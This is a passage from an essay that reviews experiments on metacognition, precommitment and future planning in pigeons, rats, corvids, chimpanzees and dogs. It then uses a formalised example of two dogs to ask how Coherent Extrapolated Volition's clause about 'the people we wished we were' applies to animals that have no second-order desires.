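The evidence for metacognition is weaker in pigeons. According to Crystal, Inman and Shettleworth thought in 1999 that their pigeons might show signs of it, but Sutton and Shettleworth cast doubt on this in 2008. Both studies let pigeons decline memory tests, but neither clearly showed them declining the tests they were likely to fail.

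On the simple model of what rats do, declining needs only a few competing response strengths, so pigeons should be able to do it as well as rats. The pigeons' failure might therefore count against the model. Crystal replies that failing a test doesn't prove an animal lacks the ability, and a better design often changes the result. One of his examples is capuchins, which used the decline option much better once the risk of a wrong answer went up.

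A later experiment with pigeons supports his reply. The birds had to remember whether a light had stayed on for 2 seconds or 8. At first they declined no more often when the test got harder, and they were no more accurate on tests they had chosen to take, but they became more accurate on chosen tests after much more training. This fits the model, because response strengths build up with training. But the pigeons may also have been able to monitor their memory all along and taken a long time to learn what the decline option was for.

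Birds have done better when they can judge an answer after giving it. *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)* (Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which some, but not all, of the pigeons and bantams (small chickens) showed appropriate confidence after a perceptual choice.

Goto and Watanabe found a similar pattern in large-billed crows in 2012. The crows saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out. Lambert and Osvath (2020), in *Investigating information seeking in ravens (Corvus corax)*, explain that after answering, a crow could choose an "escape" option that gave a lower chance of food. The crows chose it more often after wrong answers than after right ones. But they failed when they had to decide before the test whether to take it.

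Loconsole's group regards a judgement made before the test as closer to self-awareness than one made afterwards, because the bird can rely only on its memory. After answering, a crow can also use its own hesitation, the reaction-time cue described earlier. The crows' results are compatible with their judging their memories, but also with the simpler explanation that they respond to their hesitation.

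### Scrub jays and ravens that look first

Some of the best evidence from birds comes from tasks in which scrub jays, which hide food and have to find it again, look for food. Lambert and Osvath describe two experiments by Watanabe and colleagues. In one, the jays could watch through peepholes as an experimenter hid food in compartments. They looked longer into a compartment when they needed to see where the food went than when they could find it anyway.

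In the other, Watanabe and Clayton gave scrub jays a version of the ape task with two opaque tubes. The birds looked into the tubes more often when they hadn't seen which one held the food, when there had been a delay, and when someone had moved the food from one tube to the other in full view. They put most weight on the result with the moved food, because the jays did not simply go to where they had last seen it. But a bird that has just seen food in two places has two conflicting memories, and it might look because neither tube attracts it strongly enough. The delay and the move both make the memory less reliable, so the result is good evidence that looking depends on the state of the bird's memory, but weaker evidence that the bird knows this.

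Lambert and Osvath tested five ravens with three tubes. The ravens chose a tube by pecking a plastic button above it, so that choosing a tube was clearly separate from looking into it. Each bird had 96 trials. In some it saw the food go in, and in others a barrier hid this. In a third condition, the experimenters shook the tubes so that the food rattled. In a fourth, two tubes were transparent and empty, so the raven could work out that the food was in the third.

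Apes and macaques look less when they already know where the food is. The ravens looked into at least one tube on about 95% of all trials, including 93% of those in which they had watched the food go in. But they looked into fewer tubes when they had seen the food hidden (about 1.5 looks on average) or could work out where it was (1.3) than when they had no information (2.2) or the tubes rattled (2.5).

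Differences of this size don't require self-monitoring. A raven that remembers where the food is and checks there first needs only one look. A raven that doesn't remember, and looks into one tube after another until it sees food, needs one to three looks, or two on average. So the ravens clearly remembered where the food was, but they would have looked the same way whether or not they knew they remembered.

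Lambert and Osvath think the ravens may have been double-checking, like Call's traveller with the passport, because the food was good and looking took very little effort. They also suggest that ravens may have learned from experience that food they saw go into a hole isn't always there, since ravens steal each other's hidden food and sometimes only pretend to hide it. They propose making it harder to look, and testing young ravens that have not been fooled.

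### Eurasian jays and the shuffled cups

Loconsole and colleagues used a version of the conjuror's cup game with Eurasian jays. The experimenter hid a bird's favourite food, usually a waxworm, under one of two red cups, and then shuffled them. On easy trials, the cups moved once, and on hard ones three or four times. The jay could lift one red cup, or it could decline by lifting a blue cup that always held its second-favourite food. Two of nine jays lost interest. The other seven each had 88 trials, with these results:

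| Jay | Easy tests declined | Hard tests declined | Right on the hard tests taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolci | 7% | 73% | 83% |
| Jaylo | 38% | 75% | 82% |
| Poe | 16% | 71% | 80% |
| Chinook | 7% | 43% | 64% |
| Stuka | 11% | 37% | 34% |
| Homer | 16% | 34% | 42% |
| Godot | 12% | 14% | 40% |

Loconsole's group counts the jays Dolci, Jaylo and Poe as successes because they declined more than half of the hard tests and were right significantly more often than chance when they took one. A jay that had simply learned to take the blue cup after a long shuffle should have been right only half the time on the hard tests it took. The researchers call this strong evidence of uncertainty monitoring, at least in some individuals.

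Loconsole and colleagues' conclusion that the jays did what the crows couldn't seems doubtful. Dolci took only 12 of the hard tests and got 10 right, and Jaylo got 9 right out of 11. The birds could decline on every trial, so there were no forced tests to compare with these scores. All three cups were also on the table when a jay chose. A jay that had followed the food with its eyes would have been drawn to one red cup, while a jay that had lost track would have been drawn equally to both and might have chosen the blue one instead. The crows, by contrast, had failed when they had to decide before the test appeared.

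The difference between the three jays that succeeded and the four that didn't is also less clear than it looks. Chinook declined less than half of the hard tests (43%), but only 7% of the easy ones. Stuka and Homer also declined more than twice as many hard tests as easy ones. Of the four, only Godot declined about the same number of both.

Godot may have had a good reason to guess between the red cups. When the jays could choose between their two best foods in plain view, nearly all of them picked the favourite more than 90% of the time. This showed which food they preferred, but not how strongly. If a waxworm was worth more than twice as much to Godot as a piece of cheese, guessing between the red cups was a better bet than choosing the blue one, and he could have known that he was guessing. The researchers also suggest that some jays may be bolder or more impatient than others, or may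 care less about the reward because they had eaten elsewhere. They doubt that only some jays have the underlying ability.

The experimenters measured the birds' preferences carefully because the test depended on them. In Jeffrey's notation, they established the first line for each jay, such as waxworm > cheese. They did not need to find out whether any jay wanted a different preference, and a jay could pass or fail the test without having a view about its own preferences.

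### How the rats and birds compare

The table below gives results for the experiments with rats and birds in which the number of animals is clear.

| Animals | Task | Number tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | Classify a noise or decline | 8 | 3 declined hard noises more often, 5 hardly ever declined |
| Rats | Find a remembered odour or decline | 9 | All 9 declined more when memory was weak |
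| Rats | Study a cue that will disappear | 4 | No extra exploring |
| Ravens | Look into tubes before choosing | 5 | Looked nearly every time, but into fewer tubes when they knew |
| Eurasian jays | Follow shuffled cups or decline | 7 | 3 declined most hard tests and did well on the rest |

The strongest result comes from the rats that remembered odours. Every rat succeeded, each decided before it saw the possible answers, and the pattern held when the researchers changed the conditions. No bird experiment combines all three features. Birds have done well at judging an answer they have already given and at looking for hidden food, but in both cases they may be responding to their own hesitation or to a conflict between two memories.

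These results don't show that rats are better than birds at monitoring themselves. Templer suspects that rat research went slowly because psychologists had trouble finding a suitable task, and the results improved when they switched to smells. Perhaps nobody has yet found a suitable task for crows or jays. Templer also mentions a 2018 report that pigeons know when they will need a hint, and suggests that self-monitoring may have evolved separately in birds. If so, it would be more widespread than the primate studies alone suggest, but the simpler models would also have to account for more animals.

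## Experiments closest to a desire about a desire

In a smaller group of experiments, animals seem to respond to what they want or will want. Pigeons have blocked a temptation before it arrived, chimpanzees have played with toys while sweets piled up within reach, and jays have stored food they had no appetite for at the time. A desire about a desire would be more likely to show up in these experiments than in a memory test, where a jay that takes the blue cup because it has lost track of the food is responding to a gap in what it knows.

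### Pigeons that block a later temptation

People sometimes get rid of an option because they expect to choose it, as when they flush their cigarettes down the toilet or take a different route home to avoid a tempting shop. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) call this precommitment in *Don't Let Me Do That!* and note that animals do it too.

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, offered pigeons a choice between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The birds always took the smaller amount. They then added an earlier choice between two options, each followed by a delay of *T* seconds. One led to the same pair of rewards, and the other led to the larger reward alone. When *T* was short, the pigeons chose the option that kept both rewards available, and then took the smaller one. When *T* was long, they chose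 the option that left them only the larger one.

George Ainslie made the commitment a separate act in an experiment published in 1974. If a pigeon pecked a lit key, it got a little grain at once. If it left the key alone, it got more grain a few seconds later. Most of the birds pecked almost every time. Ainslie then added a key of a different colour that lit up earlier in the trial. Pecking it brought no food and only stopped the tempting key from lighting. Three of the ten birds learned to peck it consistently, and they did not peck it when it had no effect on the later key. The annotated bibliography on Ainslie's website, Picoeconomics, stresses that these few birds learned the behaviour robustly, and concludes that they were motivated "to forestall their own future behavior".

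If we take their behavior at face value, those three birds had a second-order volition. They wanted the larger amount of grain, expected to prefer the smaller one when the moment came, and did not want to act on that preference. They would therefore not be wantons in Frankfurt's sense. Still, they would not have wished to lose their preference for quick grain, which blocking the key left unchanged.

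### How a discounting curve produces the same choice

Animals and people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. This makes sense in the wild, where another animal may reach the food first or a predator may interrupt the wait. A common formula for the loss of value is

V = A/(1 + kD)

where *A* is the size of the reward, *D* is the delay in seconds, and *k* is a number that is higher for less patient animals. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. Suppose that *k* is 1 and that each second at the grain counts as one unit. Two units now are worth 2/(1 + 0) = 2. Four units after 4 seconds are worth 4/(1 + 4) = 0.8, so the bird takes the two units. Now add the same extra delay before both rewards:

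| Extra delay before both rewards | Value of the small reward | Value of the large reward | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 0.80 | Small |
| 1 second | 1.00 | 0.67 | Small |
| 3 seconds | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 5 seconds | 0.33 | 0.40 | Large |
| 10 seconds | 0.18 | 0.27 | Large |

The preference reverses once the extra delay exceeds 3 seconds. A pigeon that chooses 10 seconds ahead picks the option that leads only to the large reward, because that reward has a calculated value of 0.27, compared with 0.18 for the small one. This calculation doesn't require the pigeon to have an opinion about its preferences or a desire about its desires.

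The reversal happens because the curve drops steeply at first and then flattens out. If each second of waiting removed the same percentage of a reward's value, an extra 10 seconds would shrink both values in the same proportion, and the reward that was worth more would still be worth more.

Pigeons do reverse their preferences in this way. Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, gave six hungry pigeons a choice between the same two amounts of grain, again four seconds apart, and lengthened the delay before both from almost nothing to 12 seconds. Every bird first preferred the small amount and switched to the large one before the delay reached 8 seconds. When the experimenters removed the extra delay, four birds went back to the small amount, but two kept choosing the large one on every trial. The formula cannot explain those two, but the experiment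 took eleven months, and by then they may have been in the habit of pecking that key.

The formula also implies that impulsive animals should have more use for precommitment than patient ones. With these two rewards, the preference reverses at 4 − 1/*k* seconds of extra delay, which is 3 seconds if *k* is 1 and zero if *k* is a quarter. When *k* is a quarter, the two rewards are worth the same even if the small one is immediately available, so a more patient animal, with a lower *k*, would have no temptation to block. Mazur (2000), in *Tradeoffs among delay, rate, and amount of reinforcement*, found that pigeons discount three or four times as fast as rats do in other studies, so rats should have less use for Ainslie's extra key. Kurth-Nelson and Redish draw the same conclusion from their computer models, in which the most impulsive individuals have the strongest preference for precommitment.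 This follows directly from the curve, though it is surprising if one thinks of precommitment as a sign of self-possession.

The simplest possibility is that a pigeon learns the value of the earlier key from experience. Over many trials, one option leads to a small meal and the other to a large one, and the pigeon comes to value each option according to what usually followed it. Kurth-Nelson and Redish tested four computer models that learn in roughly this way, and only one precommitted. That model runs many valuing processes in parallel. Each discounts delayed rewards at its own constant rate, and their average is close to the hyperbolic curve.

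Suppose a bird acts on the average of two processes, one that takes away 10% of a reward's remaining value for each second of delay and one that takes away 90%. Both processes give two units now a value of 2. The first gives four units after four seconds a value of 2.62 and the second gives them practically none, so the average is 1.31 and the bird takes the small reward. If both rewards are delayed by 10 more seconds, the second process gives both practically no value, so the first determines the choice. The averages are then 0.35 for the small reward and 0.46 for the large one, and the bird takes the large one. Neither process represents the other or wants it to lose, although from the outside the bird looks like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, with one part of it resisting another.

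Kurth-Nelson and Redish also describe a more sophisticated possibility, in which a deliberative system in the brain predicts that a habitual system will make the impulsive choice and acts in advance to prevent it. That would be much closer to a second-order volition. They say that nobody knows how far precommitment depends on such insight. So the discounting explanation shows that Ainslie's three birds could have precommitted without it, but doesn't prove that they lacked it.

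*Commitment using punishment* (1996) describes a weaker form of commitment. Pigeons could choose an option on which they would be punished if they later took the small, early reward. They chose it more often when the delay before the rewards was longer. Unlike the earlier birds, they could still take the small reward afterwards, and occasionally they did and were punished. A person who did this might say that she had broken a promise to herself. The formula can explain the behavior with only a further reversal of preference, since the small reward gains value quickly as it gets close.

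The same reasoning applies to people. Someone who joins a Christmas savings club in January may just prefer presents in December to small treats in the spring, and lock the money away while that preference lasts. We believe that a smoker who throws away her cigarettes is at odds with her craving because of what else she says and does about it, and we have no such evidence for the pigeons.

### Chimpanzees that distract themselves

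Picoeconomics lists four ways people control their impulses. They can rely on physical devices or commitments to other people, turn their attention away from the temptation, manage their emotions, or make private rules. The pigeon's extra key is a physical device. In 2007, Theodore Evans and Michael Beran tested whether chimpanzees could do something more like controlling their attention.

In one task, sweets dropped one after another into a container until the chimpanzee took them, so the longer it waited, the more it got. In their review *Self‐control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, Miller, Boeckle and colleagues (2019) point out that such tasks differ from the pigeons' task because the animal cannot commit itself in advance. It has to keep resisting as long as the food is in front of it, so researchers can see how it copes.

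The chimpanzees waited longer when they had toys to play with. That alone is weak evidence, since they might have played out of boredom and waited longer because they were busy. Evans and Beran added a control condition in which the chimpanzees could see the container filling up but could not reach it. According to a news report quoted in Natural Rationality (2007), a blog about decision-making, most of the chimpanzees spent significantly more time playing with the toys when they could get at the sweets than when they couldn't. Boredom should have been about the same in both cases, but the chimpanzees had something to resist only when they could reach the sweets. The play is described in the report as a deliberate strategy for controlling the impulse.

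A pigeon that had blocked the tempting key could no longer give in, but the chimpanzees could have taken the sweets at any moment, so anything that helped them wait must have worked by making the sweets less tempting. Choosing to play for that reason would mean wanting one of their own desires to have less power over them, which is part of what the smoker wants when she stays away from the café.

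But the control condition doesn't show that the chimpanzees played *in order to* weaken the desire. They may have learned that playing led to more sweets. If a sweet fell every 20 seconds, a chimpanzee that usually gave in after three minutes would get 9 sweets, and one that played with a toy and lasted five minutes would get 15. Playing would bring extra sweets only when the chimpanzee could reach the container, because only then could it stop the sweets by giving in. So a chimpanzee that had learned only that playing led to more sweets would also play more in that condition. Or the chimpanzees may have been restless because they were torn between grabbing and waiting, and picked up whatever was nearby.

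Brian Hare, who studies chimpanzees, suggests in BioEd Online's *Chimps practise self control* that distraction may help them pass the time, since low-ranking chimpanzees often have to wait their turn for the best fruit. If so, they could have brought the habit to the experiment. Passing the time alone does not explain why they played less when the sweets were out of reach, but a habit of keeping busy near food they must not touch yet would.

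Other experiments give mixed support to the idea of a deliberate strategy. In *How Is Chimpanzee Self-Control Influenced by Social Setting?*, pairs of chimpanzees waited for sweets to accumulate. In sessions when they could reach each other, they hardly interacted and waited no longer than when they could not. The researchers wondered whether the animals were obeying an instruction to sit by their tubes, or guarding their sweets from each other. Neither idea fits all of the behaviour, because the chimpanzees sometimes walked away from their tubes and seldom lost any sweets. If they had understood in general that distraction makes waiting easier, they might have used their companions as well as their toys, unless they did not find each other very distracting.

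Dogs may do something similar without toys. According to *Reward type and behavioural patterns predict dogs’ success*, dogs that kept away from the food, lay down or looked away from it, much as children cover their eyes, were more likely to wait for a better reward. This is only a correlation, and dogs that were less tempted may have found it easier to lie down.

Grosch and Neuringer (1981), in *Self-control in pigeons under the Mischel paradigm*, also gave pigeons a version of the waiting task that the psychologist Walter Mischel designed for preschool children. A pigeon got its preferred food if it waited for the trial to end, and a less preferred food if it pecked a key to end the trial early. The birds' behaviour resembled the children's, including when they had something else to do while they waited. If a pigeon waits better when it has another activity, an animal can benefit from distraction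 without any theory about why it works.

Waiting a long time is not good evidence of a desire about one's desires either. According to Miller and colleagues, some ravens kept waiting when more than five minutes passed between pieces of food, while carrion crows managed 40 seconds. In both species, however, birds that did well on this kind of task were not reliably better at holding on to a piece of food in order to exchange it. The samples were small, so a real connection could have gone unnoticed, but so far there is little sign of a general ability to resist temptation.

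Even if the chimpanzees did mean to weaken their craving, they would not have objected to the craving itself. They would have wanted it weaker for a few minutes so that they could satisfy it better afterwards. Like Frankfurt's physician, they would have had a true second-order desire, but not one about what sort of creature to be.

### Jays that store food for a later appetite

The pigeons were hungry and the chimpanzees wanted sweets throughout the experiments. An animal that wished to be different would also have to take account of a desire it doesn't have yet. According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, named after the psychologists Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler, only humans can act on a need they don't currently feel.

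Many animals hide food for the winter, but this does not show that they act for a future desire, since a bird could hide food by instinct or because it is hungry now. *Three Levels of Consciousness* (Wechsler, 2019), a review of research on animals and children, describes the "spoon test", in which an animal has to take a tool now and keep it for a later task. Bonobos, orangutans and chimpanzees have saved tools for future use. Macaques and capuchins did not do so spontaneously, but learned to with training. However, an ape that keeps a tool may already want the food it will get with it, so saving the tool need not involve a future desire.

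In 2007, Sérgio Correia, Anthony Dickinson and Nicola Clayton tried to separate present from future desire in scrub jays. A jay that has eaten its fill of one food loses interest in it for a while but will still eat others. If the two foods were nuts and biscuits, for example, the experimenters would let a bird fill up on nuts before it could store food, so that it wanted biscuits at that moment. They would then let it fill up on biscuits before it returned to its stores, so that by then it wanted nuts. A bird that could act only on its present appetite should have stored biscuits every time. These jays first stored the food they wanted at the time, but on later trials they shifted towards the food they would want when they returned.

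Lucy Cheke and Clayton did a more demanding experiment with Eurasian jays in 2012. The birds stored food in two places and returned to each at a different time, after filling up on a different food before each visit. They had to provide for two future appetites, and the appetite they had while storing could not guide both choices. Cheke and Clayton reported that the jays stored the appropriate food for each visit.

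If the jays were really anticipating how they would feel, they had the idea of a desire different from their present one, which the smoker also needs in order to imagine herself without her craving. That would be a considerable discovery about birds. But the jay does nothing to bring about the later appetite and has no control over it. It only prepares for it, like someone who makes sandwiches right after a large breakfast.

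A simpler explanation is possible here too. The scrub jays changed what they stored only after they had been back to their stores. A bird that went back wanting nuts and found some got a better meal than one that found only biscuits. That could have strengthened its tendency to store nuts, as the grain strengthened the pigeons' tendency to choose one option. This explanation fits the jays less well than the pigeons, because a long time passes between hiding a nut and eating it. But the bird recovers the nut from the spot where it hid it, which might remind it of hiding the nut. The jays with two stores could have learned which food turned out well in each.

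Wechsler argues that simple behavioural rules may explain many of the results on planning in animals. He also distinguishes knowing something about the future from imagining oneself in it. He thinks great apes and young children can plan by using general knowledge, but that people have a sense of themselves as continuing through time only from about the age of four. A jay might similarly know that nuts will be worth having at the next visit without picturing itself wanting them.

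In 2019, Miller and colleagues listed Eurasian jays and scrub jays among the birds that researchers had shown to plan for the future. Two years later, Piero Amodio and colleagues, including Clayton, tested Eurasian jays again to find out whether jays that store a food where it will be missing remember particular past events, or only follow a rule to store more of a food wherever they have often found it scarce. In two experiments the birds' behaviour fitted neither account, as they spread their stores about evenly over the available places. The experiments tested where jays store food, not whether they can ignore their present appetite, so they don't overturn the results from 2007 and 2012. But they do make jays' planning look less dependable, and the earlier results came from only a few birds.

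### Males that feed a mate what she wants

In all these experiments, the animal might be moved by its desires without thinking of them as desires. Any ability to think of them that way might be easier to detect in how it treats other animals. Eurasian jays are a convenient species for testing this, because a courting male brings food to his mate.

In 2013, Ljerka Ostojić and colleagues let female jays eat their fill of either wax moth larvae or mealworms. Each female's mate, who could watch her eat in some trials but not in others, then chose which larvae to bring her. He tended to bring her more of the other kind when he had seen what she ate, but his choices did not follow her appetite when he hadn't, which suggests that he was not just reacting to how eagerly she took what he offered. The researchers also concluded that he was not just following his own appetite, and suggested that jays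 might attribute desires to their mates.

A male that did this would have metarepresentation, perhaps the hardest part of a second-order desire to find evidence for, but he would be representing her desire, not his own. Premack and Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", defined it as the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and to others. But evidence that an animal can do one doesn't establish that it can do the other.

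The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) explains why results of this kind are hard to interpret. Soon after Premack and Woodruff's article, Dennett and two other philosophers pointed out that if two animals are in the same state of mind, either can predict the other's behavior from its own state, without attributing a state of mind to anyone. To show attribution, researchers need a case in which the two states differ. Ostojić's group created one by letting the female, but not the male, eat until full. The planning experiments did something similar within a single bird, by giving it one appetite when it stored food and another when it returned.

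In a follow-up, Ostojić's group tested males when their own appetite conflicted with the female's. The males' choices leaned towards what they themselves wanted, although not entirely. People have the same bias when they guess what somebody else would like, so the males may still be attributing desires to their mates. But some of what a male brings his mate reflects his own desires.

A second difficulty, which researchers call the "logical problem", remains even when the two states differ. An animal can know about another's state of mind only through something it observes, and it might respond to the observation without any idea of the state behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this mainly in the case of seeing. A chimpanzee that takes food its rival can't see may know what the rival sees, or may only have noticed which way the rival is facing. Similarly, the male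 jay may think "she has had enough mealworms", or may only tend to bring something different from what he last saw her eat.

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, a prominent sceptic, proposed a way to test whether chimpanzees understand that others see. Chimpanzees would wear two kinds of goggles that differ outwardly only in the colour of their frames, and would learn by wearing them that they could see through only one kind. They would then watch another individual wearing goggles. Its behaviour would not show whether it could see, so they would have to draw on their own experience. Researchers have since run similar experiments with chimpanzees and ravens and reported positive results, though some sceptics remain unconvinced.

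One could adapt the idea to desire. A male jay might learn from his own meals that larvae from a dish with a blue rim leave him with no appetite for more, while larvae that look the same from a dish with a red rim don't. He would then watch his mate eat from one of the dishes. If he brought her different food only after she ate from the blue dish, a rule about what he had just seen her eat would not explain it, because the larvae look the same. He might still have learned to avoid whatever goes with a blue rim, so the experimenters would need further controls, but this would be better evidence than anything in the original experiment.

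Results that looked related have since become doubtful. Earlier studies had reported that jays protect their stores from thieves by taking account of what a watching bird can see or currently wants. For instance, a jay might prefer to hide a food that the watcher has had its fill of and is less likely to steal. In another 2021 paper, Amodio, Ostojić and colleagues tested whether Eurasian jays could combine both kinds of information. They ran five experiments, some of which repeated earlier work, and found little evidence that the birds responded to either kind. They therefore questioned how reliable the earlier effects were.

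Feeding a mate is different from hiding food from a thief, and the finding that male jays choose the larvae their mates want may still hold up. If it does, it will show that a male can find out what his mate wants and provide it. Parents who wish their child preferred homework to television want the child's desires to change, but nothing the male jay does suggests that he wants to change his mate's desires or his own.

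## What the clause does to a creature with no wishes about itself

If Frankfurt was right that no animal has ever had a desire about its own desires, animals would still want food, company and rest, so an AI that included them in the extrapolation base would have something to extrapolate. But the clause about the people we wished we were also requires wishes about those desires, which animals would not have.

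### Writing the clause as a function

Yudkowsky gives no formula, but the clause is simple enough to write as one. Let D be a list of a creature's first-order desires, each with a strength from 0 to 10. Let W be a list of its wishes about those desires, each naming a desire and the strength the creature wishes it had. The clause is then a function C that takes both lists and returns a new list of desires:

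C(D, W) = D, with each desire that W mentions reset to the strength W gives it

Fred might have a desire to harm Steve with a strength of 8, and a desire never to kill out of hatred with a strength of 5. If these strengths don't change, he kills Steve. But he also wishes that his desire to harm Steve had a strength of only 1. C returns strengths of 1 and 5, and Steve lives. The numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the years over which Fred's wish grows stronger, but the example shows that Fred's own wish determines which desire changes and in which direction.

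Suppose two dogs, Bruno and Tess, live together. Bruno finishes his dinner, pushes Tess aside and eats hers. His desire for her food has a strength of 6, and his desire for her company has a strength of 4. Whenever he steals her food, she avoids him for the rest of the evening, but he has never connected the two.

An AI can easily apply "knew more" to Bruno. It adds the missing fact to its model of him, and in the model he still steals, because his desire for the dinner (6) is stronger than his desire for Tess's company (4). If the second desire had been 7, the fact alone would have stopped him, just as Fred only needs to learn where the diamond is. As it is, only a change in his desires would stop him from stealing Tess's dinner. Bruno has no wishes about his desires, so W is empty, and the AI needs to know what C returns for an empty W.

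### No answer

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, posted on the discussion site LessWrong by March 2012, led to an exchange about animals. One commenter suggested working out the CEV of a dog, and another suggested trying it for *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long. Somebody replied that such animals "don't have an 'as we wish that extrapolated'", so asking for their CEV is like asking for the GDP per capita of the Klein four-group, a four-element mathematical structure with no income or inhabitants.

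The commenter was quoting Yudkowsky's requirement about which desires to count, but the reasoning also applies to the clause. If the commenter is right, C is undefined when W is empty, just as division by zero is.

Taken strictly, this means that Bruno has no extrapolated volition at all, even about matters unrelated to the clause, such as whether he wants his dinner. That is too harsh. Arbital discusses a person who prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. These preferences are circular, but letting him pick his own toppings and making sure that the pizza isn't poisonous would be more helpful than refusing to deal with him at all. An AI could help a hungry dog in a similar way.

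People also have no wishes about most of their desires. A shopper who picks up a snack has never wondered whether he wants to like snacks. If a missing wish made the clause undefined, it would be undefined for most of everyone's desires. The AI therefore needs a rule for desires that W doesn't cover, and the obvious rule is to leave them as they are. A dog whose W is empty is then an extreme case, in which the rule applies to every desire.

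Someone might object that a person's silence means more than a dog's, because being satisfied with one's desires, in Frankfurt's sense, takes some understanding of one's own state of mind. Bruno has no such understanding, so we shouldn't say he approves of his greed. But the shopper hasn't approved of anything either, and nobody thinks the AI should give up on him.

Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, rather than guess, when an extrapolation becomes too chaotic. He has spread and muddle in mind, and Bruno's empty list of wishes about himself is neither, but the same caution would make sense if the AI did treat the clause as undefined. Humans would then decide what to do about Bruno, and he would count only as far as they cared about him, as is already the case under CEV.

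### No change

Another commenter in the thread thought that a worm could have a CEV. On this view, human values need to be extrapolated because they grow and change. A worm's goals hardly change, so the extrapolation is "dead simple" and adds nothing to what the worm already wants. In the notation above, C(D, W) = D when W is empty.

The commenter's reason fits a worm better than a dog. A dog's desires change a good deal during its life, as it grows attached to some people and learns to dread the vet. Extra knowledge can also change what it would choose. So most of the extrapolation would still have an effect in Bruno's case, and only the clause would have none. The argument about the shopper reaches the same result for a better reason, that nobody has wished for a change.

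The clause returns the list of desires it receives unchanged, so the extrapolated Bruno still has desires of strengths 6 and 4, and he takes Tess's dinner. Knowledge and faster thinking might make him better at stealing. It makes no difference whether the AI applies the clause before or after it adds knowledge.

The AI would reduce Fred's hatred but let Bruno's greed count in full. This seems unfair at first, but the AI looks for agreement among all the creatures in the base, including Tess, rather than acting on one creature's extrapolated wants. Tess is hungry and Bruno has already eaten, so her desire for the food is probably stronger than his. Moret makes a similar point in response to the objection that predators might give the AI violent goals. The victims' wants would also count, and he thinks the desire to be free of intense suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can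 have.

The AI might not need to weigh the dogs against each other. Arbital says that if two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, you should bring a kind that both would like. Two full bowls in separate rooms would suit both dogs without either having to be a better dog.

### Wishes that the other conditions create

W may not have to stay empty under Moret's own proposal, which he calls Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition. The AI would aim at what all sentient beings, present and future, would agree they wanted if they had much longer to think about it in better circumstances. It would improve only its models of the animals, not the animals themselves. Moret argues that if this is possible in principle for human minds, it is probably possible for simpler ones. He also thinks every sentient being has something to extrapolate, because it at least wants to have pleasant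 experiences and avoid unpleasant ones.

He accepts that many animals can't reflect on their values, but answers that human beings also lack the capacities they would need to work out their own extrapolated volitions, and that the improvements would supply what both lack. This implies that the AI would apply the clause to Bruno only after improving its model of him until the model could think about its own desires and form wishes about them.

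The original proposal gives the idea some support, since Yudkowsky allows for wishes that we would form only after the other improvements. Arbital also lists "increased reflectivity" as one of three core directions for extrapolating a person, along with more knowledge and the consideration of more arguments.

The result now depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the AI applies the clause to Bruno first and treats it as having no effect. His desires stay at 6 and 4, the AI then improves the model's knowledge and thinking, and the improved model steals Tess's food. Suppose instead that the AI improves the model first, and the model comes to wish it were less greedy and wanted Tess's food with a strength of only 2. When the AI then applies the clause, the desires become 2 and 4, and the improved model leaves her food alone. Order needn't matter in Fred's case, since he already wishes he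 hated nobody, and the AI can use that wish whenever it applies the clause.

But the improved Bruno might form a different wish. He might notice that stealing would be more enjoyable if he didn't miss Tess afterwards, and wish that he cared less about her company. The possible results are these:

| What the AI does about the clause | Desire for Tess's food | Desire for Tess's company | What the extrapolated Bruno does |
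|---|---|---|---|
| Treats it as undefined | No value | No value | No answer |
| Treats it as idle | 6 | 4 | Takes the food |
| Improves him first, and he wishes he were less greedy | 2 | 4 | Leaves the food |
| Improves him first, and he wishes he cared less about Tess | 6 | 0 | Takes the food |

### Whose wishes they would be

Nothing about Bruno determines which of these wishes his improved model would form. He wants both the food and the company, and a wish could favour either. The outcome would depend on how the AI gave the model the ability to reflect, for example on whether the model learned about fairness before it learned about peace of mind. The wish would therefore come from the procedure, which defeats the purpose of the clause, because Yudkowsky wanted the direction of improvement to come from the creature itself.

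Moret's comparison with human beings doesn't remove the difficulty. Fred lacks a capacity that the AI would supply, because he can't work out what he would think after fifty more years. But he already wishes he hated nobody, so the AI only has to find out where that wish leads. Bruno needs the AI to supply the wish as well. Moret writes that many animals have certain cognitive capacities to a lesser degree than people do. If that were true of reflection, the AI would only be strengthening a capacity they already have. If Frankfurt is right, animals have no capacity for reflection, although research on how they monitor their own memory leaves some room for doubt.

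Moret's proposal includes a safeguard against a related problem. An AI that had to satisfy every being that will exist after it acts could create enormous numbers of digital minds with wishes that are easy to grant, and these would outweigh everybody else's. Moret would prevent this by having the AI follow, at any given time, only the volitions of beings that exist at that time. But if the AI also creates wishes in its models of existing animals, it could do much the same thing without creating new beings. It could choose the improvements that lead every dog to form the wish that is easiest to satisfy.

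The strongest defence of creating wishes is that human wishes come from outside too. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* uses this point to argue against CEV as a whole. A hunter-gatherer who wants to kill many animals and become chief might, in other circumstances, have become a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about understanding reality. The post concludes that people have no set of values that they "really" want, and that an AI extrapolating our volition would install artificial values instead of finding ours. If so, the AI would be creating Fred's wishes as well as Bruno's.

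Commenters gave two useful replies. The first was that the hunter and the mathematician need not differ in what they fundamentally want, since the mathematician may be after status or an interesting puzzle. The second was that the AI would ask our improved selves what our present selves should want, not what they want for themselves, just as you can recommend a film you have no wish to see again. The second reply also helps with dogs, since an improved Bruno might prefer chess to bones and still recommend bones for the real Bruno. But if the AI asked him whether the real Bruno should be less greedy, his answer would still depend on an opinion about greed that the improvements had given him.

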